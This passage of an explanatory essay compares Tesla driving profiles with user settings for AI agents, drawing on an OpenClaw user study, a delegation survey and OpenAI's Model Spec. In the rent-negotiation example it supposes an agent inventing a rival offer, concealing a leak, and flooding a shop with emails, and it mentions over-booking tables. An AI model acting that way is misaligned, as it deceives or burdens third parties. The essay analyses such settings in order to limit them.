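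EU governments have not yet decided. Approval needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. By late November, Italy's support had brought the number in favour to 12, according to Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ*. A vote may take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December under the system's new name. If governments reject the system, the Dutch approval and the national approvals that rely on it will lapse after six months.

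### Why the profiles say little about unavoidable harm

Tesla's speed profiles control speed and lane changes. None of them sets whether the car protects its driver or a pedestrian. FSD switches itself off when automatic emergency braking intervenes, so in a situation like the tunnel case, the emergency brakes and the driver would determine what happened, not the profile.

Tesla presumably knows how many owners use each profile. Those figures would show what drivers actually choose, which the surveys of car buyers could not, but they would be poor evidence of how people would set an ethical knob. Someone who picks the Mad Max profile wants to arrive sooner. They may never have thought about whom the car should protect in a crash, and they expect to be able to brake to avoid one.

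Speed can still determine whether a crash is avoidable. In the 30 km/h example, a car travelling at the limit stops before reaching the pedestrian, while a car at 45 km/h cannot brake in time to avoid a collision. A driver who chooses the higher speed makes a case of unavoidable harm more likely without choosing who would be hurt in it.

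## User settings for AI agents

A Tesla driver can watch the car and brake, but someone who asks an AI agent to book a flight, dispute a bill or write to a stranger usually configures the agent, leaves it to work unattended and sees the result afterwards. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the agent's work from instruction to result a *run*.

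AI agents raise the same question as cars about who sets the priorities. Suppose Daniel's landlord wants to raise his rent, and Daniel has an agent negotiate with her by email. Someone has to decide how hard the agent presses her and whether it mentions facts that weaken Daniel's case. If Daniel doesn't decide, the company that built the agent has in effect decided for him.

Unlike the car at the tunnel, an agent can usually stop and ask. The landlord can wait an hour for a reply, so Daniel could approve each decision when it comes up.

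### What OpenClaw users write about

OpenClaw is an open-source agent, released in November 2025, that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Ma and colleagues wanted to know which values its users care about and which parts of the agent those values concern.

1. They collected 1,100,308 Reddit posts and comments, written between 31 January and 26 April 2026, that mentioned OpenClaw or one of its earlier names.
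2. They screened these for first-hand accounts, which left 187,479.
3. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, looked for the main value at stake in each account, the part of the agent it concerned, and whether the agent had satisfied it. This produced 73,093 posts that fitted a list of 21 values.
4. They sorted the 21 values into six groups.

| Group of values | What its posts concentrated on | Share of the group's posts | Share of all posts | Posts with the value satisfied |
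|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable operation | What a run consumes and costs | 54.4% | 13.0% | 47.9% |
| Bounded reach | What the agent may access | 46.5% | 8.2% | 44.4% |
| Equitable access | Installing the agent and logging in | 44.7% | 11.6% | 42.8% |
| Reviewability | Records of the agent's actions, and approval points | 50.0% | About 6% | 53.9% |
| Dependable operation | The underlying AI model | 39.6% | 26.4% | 46.9% |
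| Autonomous operation | The underlying AI model | 32.8% | 26.4% | 77.3% |

In the first four groups, posts concentrated on user settings, such as what the agent may spend or when it has to ask. Ma and colleagues conclude that users keep control more through the conditions they set for a run than through what they do during it.

The pattern follows partly from how the categories were defined. One group was defined by the money and resources a run consumes, so it was bound to contain most of the posts about consumption (96.1 per cent). The results on satisfaction are more informative. Among posts that reported an outcome, OpenClaw satisfied the user's value in 67.7 per cent of posts about getting the task done, but in only 29.4 per cent of posts about the work of supervising it.

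Ma and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight to explain why supervising an agent is a burden. A *gate* is a limit the user sets once, such as one user's rule that "nothing sends without a human". A *record* lets the user check the agent's work afterwards. A *request* pauses the run until the user answers. People complained mostly about requests, especially when the agent asked again about a step they had already approved, or asked on a screen nobody was looking at.

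They therefore recommend approvals that last as long as the user intended. They also want a spending limit that the agent cannot exceed, because an alert comes only after the money is spent. One user had been paying for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled. They favour narrow default access that users can widen, much as Tesla now starts drivers on its slowest profile.

The percentages are shares of posts, so one prolific writer may count many times. People who post about a new agent in its first months are also unlikely to be typical users. Six researchers checked the model's labels on 400 posts and found 90 to 99 per cent of them correct, depending on the category. However, the team had used the same posts to develop the labels, and rare categories were less reliable.

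The study also contains little about other people. Ma and colleagues used 12 of the 13 values on a standard list and left out courtesy, reasoning that it concerns politeness between people and not how users delegate work. Of the 13 values, courtesy most directly concerns the people who receive an agent's emails. The posts are useful evidence about settings that protect the user, but they can't show how Daniel would want his agent to treat his landlord.

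### How much people want to hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports an April to July 2026 survey of 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area, which gave 2,601 judgements.

For the main question, respondents rated how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The average rating was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Respondents wanted to hand over the whole task in 15.0 per cent of cases and none of it in 16.0 per cent.

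Trust in the agent had the strongest association with how much automation people wanted. After adjustment for the other factors, each additional point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. People also wanted more automation if they were happy for the AI to lead, had used AI for the task before, or expected to save money. They wanted less if they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. Concern about privacy had no independent association with how much automation people wanted.

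These are correlations, and some connect attitudes that are hardly distinct. Someone who wants the AI to take the lead will want it to do more of the work. Respondents also reported how much each task affected the well-being of people they cared about, and this effect made no independent difference either. But Daniel's landlord may not be among the people he cares about, so the result provides little evidence of how users weigh strangers' interests.

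Respondents who wanted any automation also described how the agent should work. Of 2,156 usable answers, 48.0 per cent described an agent that carries out the task, 66.2 per cent described one that helps or works alongside them, and 25.6 per cent described both. One respondent wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this arrangement *bounded autonomy*, in which the agent does much of the work and a person keeps approval or final authority.

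Support for final authority is weaker than that summary suggests. Only 8.8 per cent of the answers explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for a person. Some respondents may have taken this for granted, since the question didn't mention it, and those who rejected automation altogether never saw the question. The respondents also knew AI well and were judging imagined agents, so people who have had an agent book the wrong flight might answer differently.

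### Four controls instead of one

Wheeler and colleagues would separate four things that a single slider from "manual" to "automatic" combines. In Daniel's negotiation they might look like this.

- *Execution* is how much of the task the agent performs. It could write every email.
- *Collaboration* is how far the user stays involved. Daniel could look up the rents of similar flats and pass them on.
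- *Leadership* is how far the agent directs the work. It could decide whether to open with a low offer.
- *Authority* is whether important actions need a person's approval. The agent could have to ask Daniel before it accepts any figure.

With only one slider, Daniel couldn't have the agent write the emails without also letting it make the final decision on his rent. Tesla's old profiles had a similar fault, because drivers who wanted a shorter following distance also got rolling stops.

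The survey gives some support for separating collaboration from automation. How much collaboration people thought a task needed had no independent association with how much automation they wanted. If the two were simply opposites, people who saw more need for collaboration should have wanted less automation. The evidence on authority is weaker because it comes from written answers rather than a rating scale.

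### Fixed rules and adjustable defaults

Most agents run on a model whose maker has already limited what users can change. OpenAI sets out its limits in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers (the businesses that build products on its models) direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

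Hard rules that neither developers nor users can override rank highest. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, gives the example of a user who asks for help making a bomb. Developers' instructions come next. A letting agency could confine its assistant to questions about its own flats, and a tenant could not lift that restriction. Defaults that the user can change rank below these. Someone who asks the model to roast them can generally set aside its policy against abuse.

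Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the revision left this hierarchy essentially unchanged. Users can override user-level principles with explicit instructions, and context alone can override the weakest defaults, called guidelines.

One change does affect other people, who often bear the side effects of an agent's actions. The principle that the model should control and communicate these side effects used to be a fixed rule, but OpenAI has moved it to the user level. For example, an agent trying to get a restaurant table might book six and cancel five at the last minute. The rules against harm still apply, but five empty tables may be too minor to trigger them. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but passes on an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

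OpenAI is also wary of the paternalism that Millar criticised. Its model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as the user's decision.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. This difference in emphasis could affect users. A ranked list of rules makes it easier for them to find out beforehand what they may change. A model that relies more on judgement may better handle cases that no rule covers, but its behaviour is somewhat harder to predict.

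Cars have a similar structure of fixed limits and adjustable defaults, but different people set the limits.

| | Self-driving cars in Germany | Tesla's driver assistance in Europe | Agents built on OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the fixed limits | Legislature and regulators | Regulators, partly at Tesla's request | OpenAI, within the law |
| Example of a limit | The car must not rank its occupants above other people | The driver may set at most 10 per cent above the speed limit | The model must not help make a bomb |
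| Who chooses within the limits | The manufacturer | The driver | The developer, then the user |

OpenAI can move a principle from one level to another without legislative approval. Its limits are also less exact than a cap on a speed setting, because they depend on training a model to follow them. Limits outside the model are firmer. An agent with no access to Daniel's bank account can't pay from it, however it interprets his instructions.

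The Spec also gives broad control to developers, the businesses between OpenAI and the user. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) justified this by trusting that developers who restrict users too heavily will be less competitive. Competition protects users who can switch to another product, but not the landlord, who isn't a customer. A business might even win customers by offering an agent that presses her harder.

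### An agent that negotiates the rent

Suppose the landlord asks for £1,100 a month. Daniel would move out rather than pay more than £1,090, and she would look for a new tenant rather than accept less than £1,020. Any rent in between suits both of them better than parting, so they have £70 a month to divide. Let *h* be the share of that £70 the agent tries to win for Daniel:

rent = 1,090 − 70*h*

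Neither side knows the other's limit, so an agent that presses harder is more likely to end the talks without a deal. The following comparison of two settings uses invented probabilities of agreement.

| Setting | Rent if they agree | Chance of agreement | Daniel's expected gain | Landlord's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even (*h* = 0.5) | £1,055 | 95% | 0.95 × 35 = £33.25 | 0.95 × 35 = £33.25 |
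| Hard (*h* = 0.9) | £1,027 | 60% | 0.60 × 63 = £37.80 | 0.60 × 7 = £4.20 |

Daniel gains £4.55 a month on average by choosing the hard setting, which costs his landlord £29.05. Johanna's selfish car similarly lowered her own risk by 1 unit and raised other people's by 5.

A selfish setting served Johanna whatever the other drivers chose, but Daniel's best setting depends on the landlord's. If the landlord's agent also holds out for 90 per cent of the £70, there is no deal, and Daniel would do better to settle for £7 than to lose the flat. A hard setting therefore works best for whoever convinces the other side that the setting will not change, which gives users a reason to pick an extreme setting early and announce it.

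Agents also remove the limit that effort places on how long people pursue a complaint. Most people give up on a disputed refund after a few emails. An agent could send a small shop thirty emails with almost no effort from its user, and somebody at the shop would have to read them. A cap on the number of messages would protect the shop without weakening an honest claim.

The second setting controls whether the agent volunteers unfavourable facts. Daniel can't easily move before June because his daughter has exams. He has also caused a slow leak under the bath by fitting a tap badly. Mentioning the exams would let the landlord hold out for more, and people normally keep such things to themselves when they bargain. But if the agent conceals the leak, the water will reach the flat below. A single candour setting would make the agent disclose both facts or neither.

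The agent could also lie, for example by claiming that Daniel has an offer of a cheaper flat when he has none. OpenAI describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That seems to rule out the invented offer, but an agent could meet this description without mentioning the exams.

| Setting | Effect on Daniel | Effect on other people | Who might control it |
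|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent sends him updates | Convenience | None | Daniel |
| Whether it must ask before accepting a rent | Protects him from a bad deal | The landlord waits a little longer | Daniel |
| Whether it mentions the exams | Weakens his position | The landlord may get a higher rent | Daniel |
| How hard it presses | May lower his rent | The landlord loses money and time | Daniel, up to a cap |
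| Whether it reports the leak | He may have to pay for the repair | Protects the landlord and the neighbour below | Fixed: it reports the leak |
| Whether it may invent an offer | May lower his rent | Deceives the landlord | Fixed: never |

Only the first setting affects Daniel alone. The second shows that bounded autonomy can protect the user without protecting others. Daniel is protected because he approves the final figure, but by then the landlord has already received every message. Daniel could insist on approving each email, which would let him catch a bullying tone, but he might soon find the requests as tiresome as OpenClaw's users did.

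A moderately selfish setting is easier to defend here than in a car. Unlike a pedestrian or the neighbour under the leak, the landlord has agreed to negotiate, expects Daniel to look after his own interests, and can refuse his offer or use an agent of her own.

A setting's effect also depends on who is on the other side. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments in which consumers who delegated transactions to weaker models could be at a systematic financial disadvantage. If a large property company owned the flat and used a stronger model, the hard setting might only make up for Daniel's weaker model. He might therefore prefer to have his agent press a company hard but go easy on a retired teacher with one flat to let. Like the generous passenger in the car park, he would then depend on the other side to describe itself truthfully.
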